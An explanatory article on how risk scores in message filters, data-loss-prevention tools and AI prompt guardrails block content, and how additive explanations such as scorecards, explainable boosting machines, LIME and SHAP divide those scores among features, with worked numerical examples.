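# Additive explanations of the risk scores that block or flag messages

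## How a weighted score blocks a message and how its parts are reported

Many organisations run software that scans messages before they reach their destination and blocks some of them. An employer's system may keep a customer's card number from being sent to an AI assistant, a social network may hold back a post, and an AI company may decline a request that looks like malware development. Many of these systems compute a numerical *risk score* for each message and act when the score reaches a set *threshold*.

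An obvious way to explain a block is to show how much of the score comes from each feature of the message, such as the password or the phone numbers. An *additive explanation* does this with a starting value and one number per feature, called that feature's *contribution*. The starting value and the contributions add up to the score or approximate it.

Researchers disagree about the value of such lists. Some hold that a score with consequences for people should be a plain sum, so that the breakdown is the calculation itself. Others think one can divide the score of any classifier (a program that sorts messages into classes such as safe and unsafe) fairly among its inputs, but critics reply that the division does not describe the classifier. Another consideration is that a person affected by a *false positive*, a harmless message that the system blocks or flags, may want to contest it.

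### From text to decision

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects text or files leaving an organisation and warns, redacts or blocks when they seem to contain sensitive data. Companies long used it mainly on outgoing email and files, and now also use it on the prompts that employees send to AI assistants. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a DLP layer for prompts at PayPal, on the gateway through which the company's developers and applications reach outside language models.

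*Detectors* first check the message. Each looks for one thing, such as an API key (a string that a program uses to prove its identity to an online service), and passes on its result. Most detectors for structured data combine a pattern with supporting evidence. In Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, the detector for an Argentine identity number looks for eight digits separated by full stops and reports a match only if a keyword such as "DNI" also appears within 250 characters. Microsoft grades that match as medium confidence, which has a value of 75; low is 65 and high is 85. A rule that accepts only high-confidence matches produces the fewest false positives but misses the most real cases.

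Pattern rules cannot distinguish a patient's date of birth from a meeting date if both are written the same way. PayPal therefore runs a trained detection model alongside them that uses the surrounding words.

The system then has to turn several detector results into one decision. In a weighted scheme, it adds up the weights of the detectors that found something, caps the total, and compares it with one or more thresholds. The resulting action can be milder than a block. Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGPT*, propose a guardrail for company use of language models that combines its signals into risk grades. It blocks a prompt at high risk, asks the user to confirm at medium risk, and at low risk replaces the sensitive item with a placeholder and lets the rest through. PayPal's gateway can also replace a sensitive value with a realistic substitute in the same format and restore the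 original in the model's reply. If the inspection cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request, so a user there can be blocked without any detector result.

### One message, three detectors

Vendors seldom publish their weights, but in *Resilient Write*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) give the weights for a scorer they built for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and edit files on a developer's machine. The scorer checks a draft before the agent writes it to disk. It has seven families of patterns, including API keys (weight 0.35), personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers (0.15), and private-key blocks (0.50). A private key is the secret half of a pair used in encryption and digital signatures.

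Each weight reflects how likely the pattern is to trigger another content filter downstream, not how dangerous the pattern is. The 0.50 for a private key therefore doesn't mean that leaking one does more harm than leaking an API key.

Repeated matches count for less than the first. With w for the weight of a family and n for the number of distinct matches in it, the raw score is the sum, over all families with at least one match, of

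w × min(1.5, 1 + 0.25 × (n − 1)).

A second match thus adds a quarter of the family's weight, and a third adds another quarter, which brings the family to its limit of one and a half times its weight. The scorer also adds fixed amounts for size, such as 0.15 for a file over 100 kilobytes. It then caps the total at 1 and assigns a verdict: "high" from 0.70, "medium" from 0.40, "low" from 0.10, and "safe" below that.

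Suppose a short message contains one API key, three different email addresses and one private-key block. This example assumes that no other family fires and that the size rules add nothing. The first assumption matters because a private key is a long run of encoded characters, and a separate family adds 0.20 for unbroken runs of more than 200. The example also assumes that the system blocks every message it rates "high", although the published scorer only returns a verdict and suggests actions.

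| Family | Weight | Matches | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 0.35 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.350 |
| Personal data | 0.15 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.225 |
| Private-key block | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Total before the cap | | | | 1.075 |
| Score shown | | | | 1.0 |

The score is above 0.70, so the system blocks the message. The scorer reports the verdict, the score, the suggested actions and the patterns it found. It cuts each pattern to 16 characters so that the report does not leak the secret. The report leaves out the contributions, but anyone with the published weights can calculate them.

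### The form of an additive explanation

Every additive explanation has the form

score = starting value + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

For the raw total in the example, this gives 1.075 = 0 + 0.35 + 0.225 + 0.50. The starting value is zero because a message in which nothing fires scores zero. That message is the *reference*, or baseline, which is the message or average against which the contributions are measured. The choice is so natural here that it is easy to overlook. If a classifier gives even a blank message some score, or its designers prefer to compare with the average message, the starting value will be different and the contributions will change too.

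Even in this easy case, the listed entries do not add up to the displayed score of 1.0. A designer could print the uncapped total and mention the cap, add a line of −0.075 for the cap, or shrink every entry in proportion, to about 0.326, 0.209 and 0.465. The first two options follow the calculation, but the shrunken figures appear nowhere in it. No entry, shrunken or not, equals the amount the displayed score would drop if the sender deleted that item, which is a separate test. The cap also hides how far the total exceeded 1.0. A message that set off all seven families once would total 2.20 and show the same 1.0.

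The raw score is a sum of the features' contributions if each feature is a whole family, but not if each feature is a single email address. The first address counted adds 0.15, the next two add 0.0375 each, and a fourth would add nothing, even though the addresses are interchangeable and any of them could have come first. This is an *interaction*, an effect that depends on two or more features together, and the scorer has no rule for assigning it to particular addresses.

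### Scores that are sums, and sums computed afterwards

An *additive model* is a classifier whose score is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. The Resilient Write scorer is an additive model with families as its features, except that it caps the score at 1. The open-source OWASP Core Rule Set, which screens traffic to websites, uses a much older and more widely used scheme of the same type. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each rule that matches a request adds 5, 4, 3 or 2 points depending on its severity, and by default the firewall denies the request once the total reaches 5. It would therefore deny a request that matches one warning rule (3 points) and one notice rule (2 points), but allow a request that matches only one of them. The log normally records each matched rule and the data that triggered it, so an administrator can reconstruct the total rule by rule.

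The score can be reconstructed exactly from its parts, but the parts still need careful interpretation. A single critical match adds 5 points, which is enough to block a request, so any further matches raise the score without changing the outcome. The total also depends partly on how many rules cover an attack. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request, so one such attack easily collects 15 or 20 points, while a rare attack covered by a single rule gets 5. The higher score does not mean that the attack is three or four times as dangerous. An optional setting also lets the firewall block a request based on its headers alone, without inspecting the body. The list of contributions is then accurate but omits any rules that would have matched in the body.

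Most modern classifiers of free text do not add up separate terms. A neural network passes the whole message through many layers of arithmetic in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it. The network was not designed to be interpretable, and a list of contributions for it is a *post-hoc explanation*, computed after the fact. The list looks like one for an additive score and may even sum exactly to the network's score, because some methods choose the contributions to make them do so.

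Suppose a classifier gives a message a score of 0.9 if it contains both a password and the name of the server that the password opens, and 0.1 otherwise. An additive explanation of a message with both has to divide the extra 0.8 between them. It could give 0.4 to each item or all 0.8 to the password, and the parts would add up correctly either way. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, would give 0.4 to each. But neither explanation shows that each item raises the score only when the other is present. A reader who assumed from the even split that the classifier was additive would expect a message with only the password to score 0.5, but it scores 0.1.

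When the listed contributions add up to an additive model's score, the list repeats the model's calculation. In a post-hoc explanation, a correct total shows only that the method did its arithmetic correctly. It leaves open the explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the classifier's behavior on the message explained.

### What deployed systems compute, and what the blocked person sees

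Some large systems do not use a weighted score. Purview, Microsoft's suite of data-protection tools, screens the prompts that employees type into Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work. Microsoft (2025) added the feature to its roadmap in October 2025 and, by the end of March 2026, listed its general release as rolling out. According to Microsoft's release announcement, an administrator writes a rule that lists types of data and sets a confidence level and a number of instances. If a prompt meets the rule, Copilot gives no answer and searches neither the organisation's data nor the web. Microsoft maintains more than 300 of these data types, most of them patterns, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025).

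In its documentation Microsoft gives the example of a company that does not want Canadian addresses or EU debit card numbers in prompts. The "or" does all the work. A prompt that contains both types meets the rule twice over, and an explanation that credited each with half of the block would describe a calculation that never took place. The confidence values of 65, 75 and 85 do not change this, since the rule uses them to decide which matches to accept and does not add them together. The full explanation of a Purview block is a short sentence that names the data type. (It would have to mention typed text as well, because Purview does not scan files that a user uploads with the prompt.)

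The employee may not see that sentence. According to the documentation, the user reads that the request contains sensitive information which the organisation has blocked Copilot from using. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) replaced its various messages with a standard notice that an organisational policy restricted some content, in some cases with a link to more information. The same notice now appears when Copilot omits a labelled file or an outside email from an answer. Microsoft presents the change as a gain in transparency, and the notice does make clear that the cause is a policy and not a fault in the service. Administrators receive alerts that show the policy and the type of data detected. Email DLP notices can give the sender more detail. The one reproduced in University of Idaho's *What is the "Send blocked" notice when sending sensitive information in email?* (2025) states that the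 message went to someone outside the organisation and contained a "Credit Card Number".

Commercial gateways, which sit between a company's staff and outside AI services, more often compute a composite risk, though not always by addition. SurePath AI grades a prompt as low, medium or high risk. It takes the highest of three grades, which cover the AI service in use, harmful or manipulative content, and the purpose of the request. It separately grades the possible damage from exposing the data in the prompt. A three-by-three table then converts the two results into the overall level. For example, if an employee asks a low-risk service to draft an internal document and pastes in colleagues' email addresses, the prompt is medium risk.

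Taking a maximum discards information that a sum would keep. In another of SurePath AI's examples, the service carries medium risk, but the prompt contains an apparent attempt to manipulate the model, which counts as high risk. The final level is therefore high, and it would still be high if the service's risk were low. Any list of contributions for the final level would be a post-hoc explanation, even though every step of the procedure is public. The vendor sets the weightings behind the individual grades, and customers cannot change them.

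Administrators at SurePath AI's customers can look up the risk scores of each prompt. The person who typed the prompt sees a message about what the system detected and what it did under SurePath AI's *Sensitive Data policy*. The policy allows more specific detections, such as personal data, to block a prompt, but the "High-risk Request" signal, which combines several signs of elevated risk, can trigger at most a warning. This is a sensible caution for a combined signal, and it also spares the vendor from explaining a block that no single detection accounts for.

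Other gateways do block on a score. Cloudflare scores prompts from 1 to 99 for signs of prompt injection (text written to make a model disregard its instructions), and lower scores are more suspicious. A customer who blocks prompts scoring below 50 instead of below 30 catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate prompts. When Merge blocks a request, it returns an error code meaning that the score reached the block threshold, but the sample response includes neither the score nor the threshold. The banner in CrowdStrike's *User experience* consists of a line such as "Malicious Prompt was detected and blocked" and a request number to quote to support staff. Cato Networks lets the customer's administrator choose whether to include details of what triggered the block.

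Neural-network classifiers have a score and a threshold but no detectors to list. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a prompt or a reply and produce a risk category and a score from 0 to 100. They suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement, so a prompt that scores 50 is unacceptable on a strict or moderate platform and acceptable on a loose one. The model outputs the score as a single number. It also learned to write a rationale before the score, but the rationale is prose and doesn't break the score into numbers that add up to it.

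When the safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude models block a request, the response gives a category but no numbers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, the response names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and includes a sentence saying that the request could enable that kind of harm. Both fields are empty when the refusal fits none of the named areas. Anthropic adds that harmless security work can also trigger the "cyber" category. In Anthropic's own apps, by default, users of Claude Fable 5 see a notice that the conversation has moved to another model, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Developers and users can't work out from these responses how much any phrase contributed. That would require running the classifier on altered versions of the message and recording its score each time, which normally only the operator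 can do.

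## The view that the score itself should be a simple sum

One way to avoid misdescribing a classifier is to build one simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She writes mainly about criminal justice and medicine, where a wrong decision can do lasting harm, and objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it.

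### Rudin's argument

Rudin holds that explanations of one model by a second "must be wrong". If the second model always agreed with the first, the organisation could use the second alone. An organisation that keeps both therefore has an explanation that sometimes differs from the model. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing it.

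This argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true of an opaque classifier, for example that a certain message would have scored 0.1 without the password. Rudin considers such statements, known as *counterfactual explanations*, insufficient for serious decisions, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person.

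Her second point is that a model can predict another model's output well and still rely on different features. COMPAS, a commercial product used in US courts, estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model of the scores can give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. Similarly, if passwords nearly always appear next to server names in the messages a DLP filter scores, an explanation could attribute scores to the password when the classifier bases them on the server name, and still predict almost every score correctly.

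Rudin also argues that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She therefore suggests a legal rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

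### Scorecards and fitted curves

The simplest model of this type is a points-based scorecard. Rudin reproduces one for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. An algorithm chose its features and points. The scorecard has five lines, so the person being scored could check the result by hand. Release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds one point, release at 40 or over subtracts one, and the other three lines each add a point for some aspect of the person's arrest record. If none of the arrest lines applies, a 20-year-old has one point, which corresponds to a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old has −1 point, which corresponds to 11.9%.

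A scorecard is crude because each line is either on or off. A *generalized additive model* replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature. In the notation of Koike (2026), in *BAM*, with p for the predicted probability, the model is

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

Here x₁ to xₘ are the features, f₁ to fₘ are the curves, and β₀ is the starting value. For a yes-or-no decision, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, positive or negative.

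The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a widely used version. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) explains that an EBM builds each feature's curve from small decision trees that use only that feature. Training starts from a constant score. The program fits a tree on the first feature to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the score, and moves on to the next feature. After many rounds, it adds up each feature's trees to get that feature's curve.

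A designer could raise one curve by 2 and lower β₀ by 2 without changing any score, so setting each curve's level requires a convention. The usual one is to shift every curve until it averages zero over the training data. The starting value β₀ is then the average score, and each contribution is the amount its curve moves the score above or below that average. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) applies the same convention to the curves it compares.

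The finished model is a set of graphs. An auditor could see that the risk score rises with each phone number in a message, up to three, and then stays flat, and could question this before the filter has blocked anyone. For a single message, each feature's contribution is the height of its curve at that message's value. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls these explanations exact, because the model adds up the same contributions to make its prediction.

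The contributions are exact on the log-odds scale. In one of Koike's examples, which predicts whether a passenger on the *Titanic* survived, the starting value is −0.010 and the three contributions are 0.005, −2.012 (for age and class) and 0.097. The four numbers add up to about −1.92, a survival probability of about 13%. But how much a given contribution changes the probability depends on where the probability starts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 5% only to about 12%.

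### Terms for pairs of features

The formula cannot represent an interaction, such as the one between the password and the server name, so EBMs can include extra terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) that each depend on two features. The earlier classifier, which scores 0.9 for a message with both items and 0.1 otherwise, can then be written exactly as a starting value of 0.1 plus a pair term that adds 0.8 when both are present.

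Another form of the model produces the same score for every message. It gives 0.4 to the password and 0.4 to the server name, with a pair term of −0.4 when exactly one of them is present. For a message with both, the list now has two entries of 0.4 and nothing for the pair. So once a model includes pair terms, even an exact list depends partly on a convention for dividing effects between single features and pairs.

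Pair terms can make a model much more accurate. Koike found that they cut an EBM's typical error from 99.8 to 49.4 on a dataset of bicycle rentals, but made almost no difference on datasets about income and diabetes. They also add graphs to read. The standard EBM software allows five pair terms per feature by default. Koike reduced this to one for every two features to draw the *Titanic* model, and still found the plots hard to understand as a whole and some of the curves too irregular to interpret.

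His alternative restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 such terms, the error on the bicycle data was 66.0, so a model that a person could plausibly inspect kept most of the gain from using pairs of features.

### A text filter with visible reasons

SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, has long applied an additive score to free text. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program tests each email against its rules, adds the scores of those that match, and classifies the email as spam if the total reaches a required level, which is 5.0 by default. Rules can have negative scores, so evidence that an email is legitimate lowers the total. An email that matches rules worth 3.2, 2.4 and −0.5 points would score 5.1 and count as spam.

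A report in an email's headers names the rules it matched, so administrators can see the reasons for its score. ConfigServer's *how do i change the score for a specific spamassassin test* tells them to look up the rule names there and give a rule a new score if it causes false positives. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* calls the default threshold aggressive and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for internet providers. It advises against automatically deleting flagged email, and says that anyone who does should limit it to very high scores, such as 15.0 or more.

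A training program chooses most of Apache SpamAssassin's rule scores together so that the filter as a whole makes few mistakes, instead of developers judging how bad each pattern is. SpamAssassin used a genetic algorithm for this up to version 3.0.0 and has since used a perceptron, a single artificial neuron with one weight per rule. A rule can therefore get a low score because other rules already catch the same emails. A spam report correctly shows how many points a rule added, but the reader can't infer from them how suspicious the pattern would be by itself.

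Public rules also help spammers, who can rewrite an email until it passes. Rudin's answer to the general worry about gaming is that people can game a system mainly when it measures the wrong thing. For example, someone who raises their credit score should have become more creditworthy. This answer is weaker for content filters, because a spammer who removes a suspicious phrase is still sending spam.

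### Accuracy compared with opaque models

Additive models do well against the older opaque methods on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalized additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), an EBM with pair terms predicted claim size slightly better than XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

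Larger and more recent comparisons are less favourable. TabArena is a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91%. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings in November 2026 for 99 entries on 51 datasets:

| Method | Elo | Average error reduction still available |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (tuned) | 1,220 | 21% |
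| XGBoost (tuned) | 1,336 | 18% |
| Kumo-Tabular (highest rated) | 1,957 | 4% |

The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on each dataset. XGBoost should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, but the gap between them is small. The tuned EBM was much further behind the top entry, by 333 points in the original *TabArena* (2025) results and by 737 in November 2026.

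These figures weaken part of Rudin's case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, says that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data. She can still argue that benchmarks use fixed datasets, whereas analysts who can read their model find errors in the data and correct them. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data.

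Choosing an interpretable model is also harder for yes-or-no decisions such as blocking than for predicting quantities. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no method led consistently at sorting cases into two classes, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

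None of these comparisons concerns free text. Rudin's grid project used written trouble tickets, but alongside inspection records and other structured data, and the final models relied on features that the team constructed. The loss of accuracy is probably larger on text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features at once, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "Kill" is alarming in some messages and routine in a question about killing a computer process. A pair term could handle that case, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many distinctions depend on more than two words.

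*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough indication of how much accuracy is lost by using a simple sum. It describes a filter for prompts that try to get around an AI model's safety rules. On the paper's test prompts, a fixed keyword filter was right 75.02% of the time, and about 31% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. The paper's own filter, which uses neural networks, was right 99.98% of the time. An additive model with learned weights for thousands of words would probably do better than a fixed keyword list, so the comparison overstates the loss.

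### Removing items from the three-detector message

The scorer by Agyemang and colleagues allows a direct test of whether the contributions describe it exactly. If they do, removing an item should lower the score by that item's contribution. The example message had a raw total of 1.075 and a displayed score of 1.0, and the system blocked messages at 0.70.

| Item removed | Score left | Fall in displayed score | Stated contribution | Result |
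|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.350 | Blocked |
| Three email addresses | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.225 | Blocked |
| Private-key block | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.500 | Allowed |

The raw total passes the test in every row, and the displayed score fails in every row by 0.075. The raw total exceeded the cap by that amount, so a removal changes the displayed score only if it lowers the total by more than 0.075. Removing one of the three email addresses lowers the total to 1.0375, and removing a second lowers it to exactly 1.0. The sender sees a displayed score of 1.0 after both removals, the same as before.

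The difference can mislead a sender who is trying to fix a blocked message. If thess score is 1.0 and the API key contributes 0.35, the sender would expect the message to score 0.65 without the key and pass. It actually scores 0.725, and the system blocks it again. A sender who knew the raw total could work out that the removed items must contribute more than 0.375 in total. Removing the private key is enough by itself. Otherwise, the sender has to remove both the API key and the emails, which lowers the score to 0.50.

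The practical advantage of an additive model is that a person with the uncapped total, the threshold and the contributions can calculate the result of removing any combination of families without access to the classifier. A post-hoc list for a neural network doesn't generally allow this.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Lenders have decades of experience in deriving reasons from scorecards, because US law requires them to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The message that does this is an *adverse action notice*, and the short standard phrases that lenders use in it are *reason codes*.

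Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that decides by credit score must give reasons that relate only to factors the system scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

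Regulation B bars a lender from simply citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, according to a passage quoted on BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*. Many notices about blocked messages, such as Merge's error code, would not meet this standard. But Regulation B applies to credit and gives no rights to someone whose prompt or post a filter has blocked.

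The duty was still in force in November 2026, when *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) described it as current law. The paper also examines a bank's proposal to choose the reasons with Shapley values.

Since a notice has room for only a few reasons, the lender needs a way to rank the factors. The CFPB gives two example methods, which both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results to one of them.

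The two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant has 25 points for payment history and 20 for length of residence. Applicants near the pass mark average 40 and 30 on these factors, so compared with them, the applicant's larger shortfall is in payment history, by 15 points to 10. Applicants as a whole average 42 and 45, so compared with them, the larger shortfall is in length of residence, by 25 points to 17. Both rankings are accurate, but they compare the applicant with different groups. The comparison with people who only just qualified is probably more useful to someone planning to apply again.

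### The reference can reverse a ranking

The same thing happens in a message filter. Suppose a score has two features, an API key with a weight of 0.35 and an email address with a weight of 0.15, and a message contains one of each. The contributions measured from an empty message are 0.35 and 0.15, so the API key ranks first.

Now suppose that the filter serves a team of programmers, and that 90% of their messages contain an API key but only 10% contain an email address. The average message then gets 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 from API keys and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 from email addresses. Measured from that average, the contributions are the differences:

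| Reference | Starting value | API key | Email address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty message | 0 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| Average message | 0.330 | 0.035 | 0.135 | 0.50 |

The email address now has the largest contribution, almost four times the next largest. Both lists are exact and come from a classifier that anyone can read in full. An EBM with centred curves would produce the second list.

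The sender who wants to lower the score needs the first list, because deleting the API key still removes 0.35. An administrator looking for what is unusual about the message may prefer the second. The average reference also gives contributions to things that are absent. A message without an API key would show −0.315 for that feature, which could confuse a sender who had never thought of including one. Building the classifier as a sum therefore doesn't settle which feature mattered most. The designer still has to choose a reference and should tell the reader which one it is. (For models that are not sums, the choice also affects how a method simulates a missing feature.)

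### When the terms themselves are opaque

The main objection to this view is that a sum can be perfectly transparent while its terms are not. Sentra-Guard shows how. Its final score is

S = w₁ × P_C + w₂ × R + w₃ × P_Z,

and it blocks the prompt if S reaches the threshold. P_C is the probability of harm according to a transformer, a type of neural network, with about 184 million parameters. R measures how closely the prompt resembles known harmful and safe prompts. P_Z comes from another neural network, which estimates whether the text fits the label "harmful" better than "safe".

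If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the three components return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the contributions are 0.45, 0.24 and 0.12, which add up to 0.81. A person whose prompt was blocked learns from these numbers that a classifier found it harmful, which they already knew. Hasan and colleagues report that some false positives came from technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory instrument for measuring heat. A chemist who received the three numbers couldn't tell that the word "bomb" was the problem.

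SpamAssassin has a milder version of the same difficulty. Some of its rules report the result of a statistical classifier trained on earlier email, and that result appears in the list as a single entry. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, these rules get their scores from the same training as the rest, and the scores can look strange.

Defenders of additive models can reply that Sentra-Guard is not the kind of model they recommend. Rudin asks for a model whose form makes it useful to someone in the field, and in her claims about accuracy she assumes features that already mean something to people. By that standard, both the sum and every term in it must be readable. A DLP filter can often meet this standard, because a card number or a private key has a recognisable format and the sender can check whether the message contains one. A filter that judges the intent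 behind a request starts without such features. Its designers would have to define some, such as "asks for working attack code", and would probably need a neural network to detect them.

Even when the terms are opaque, a sum lets a reviewer see which one to examine first. If most of Sentra-Guard's score came from R, the operator could retrieve the stored prompts that the message resembled, and the sender could point out the differences. The operator would have only a probability if most of the score came from P_C, and would need a post-hoc method to connect it to words in the prompt.

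## The view that any classifier's score can be divided fairly among its inputs

Anyone who can run a classifier can delete part of a message, run the classifier again and see how the score changes. Post-hoc methods turn many such trials into a list of contributions. The developers of these methods accept that a simple model is its own best explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from that premise in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, but argue that the most accurate classifiers are often too complicated to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remark that a scorecard with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. They wanted a method that needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so that an organisation could replace the classifier and keep the same form of explanation.

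*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes removal-based explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output of the classifier to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Two analysts explaining why the same message was blocked can get different lists of feature influences if they choose differently.

For example, a small classifier might start at 0.1, add 0.2 if the message is going to a destination the company has not approved, and add another 0.6 only if the message contains both a customer name and an account number. A message with all three features scores 0.9. Removing either the name or the account number lowers the score to 0.3, and switching to an approved destination lowers it to 0.7. These drops of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 1.4, although the score is only 0.8 above its starting value. Deleting one item at a time therefore doesn't produce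 an additive explanation here, because it counts the joint effect of the name and the account number twice.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single message. It treats the message as a set of words that are either present or absent, whatever representation the classifier uses internally. For text it works as follows:

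1. Make altered copies of the message by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the words that remain, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting most.

LIME uses the weights of its linear model as the contributions. According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), it makes 1,000 copies of the message. For each copy, it draws the number of words to delete, then the words themselves, and deletes every occurrence of each chosen word. If "password" appears four times in a message, it therefore gets only one contribution.

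In symbols, with f for the classifier, g for the linear model and x for the original message, LIME minimises the sum over the altered copies z of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits g to a fixed number of words, ten in several of the experiments, so that a person can read the result.

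The example has only eight possible copies, so one can do the fit by hand. The table compares two ways of weighting them. The second method halves a copy's weight for each item removed, as a simple stand-in for LIME's formula.

| Weighting | Starting value | Name | Account number | Destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies equal | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Halved for each item removed | −0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

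Neither total reaches the true score of 0.9. If the weights fell much more steeply with distance, the starting value would approach −0.5 and the contributions would approach 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the same numbers that deleting one item at a time gives. The contributions of the name and the account number therefore depend on how much weight the analyst gives to distant copies, a setting independent of the classifier.

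Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is far from linear even near the message, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the equal-weight version above, the linear model misses each of the eight scores by 0.15, which would be a useful warning on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9.

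### The Shapley value

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, guarantees that the credits given to the features add up to the difference between the score and a baseline score. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The method adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the score. Since that change can depend on which features have already been added, the method averages it over all possible orders.

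For the example, the reference is a message with no name, no account number and an approved destination, which scores 0.1. Three features can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Name | Account number | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, account, destination | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Name, destination, account | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Account, name, destination | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Account, destination, name | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
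| Destination, name, account | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Destination, account, name | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

Whichever of the name and the account number comes later gets the whole 0.6. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3 on average, and the explanation is 0.9 = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2.

The changes in each row take the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so they always add up to exactly 0.8, and so do their averages. The total would be exact for any classifier, however complicated.

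The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i. With d for the number of features, S for a set of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) for the score when only the features in S are present, the contribution of i is the sum over all such sets of

[|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

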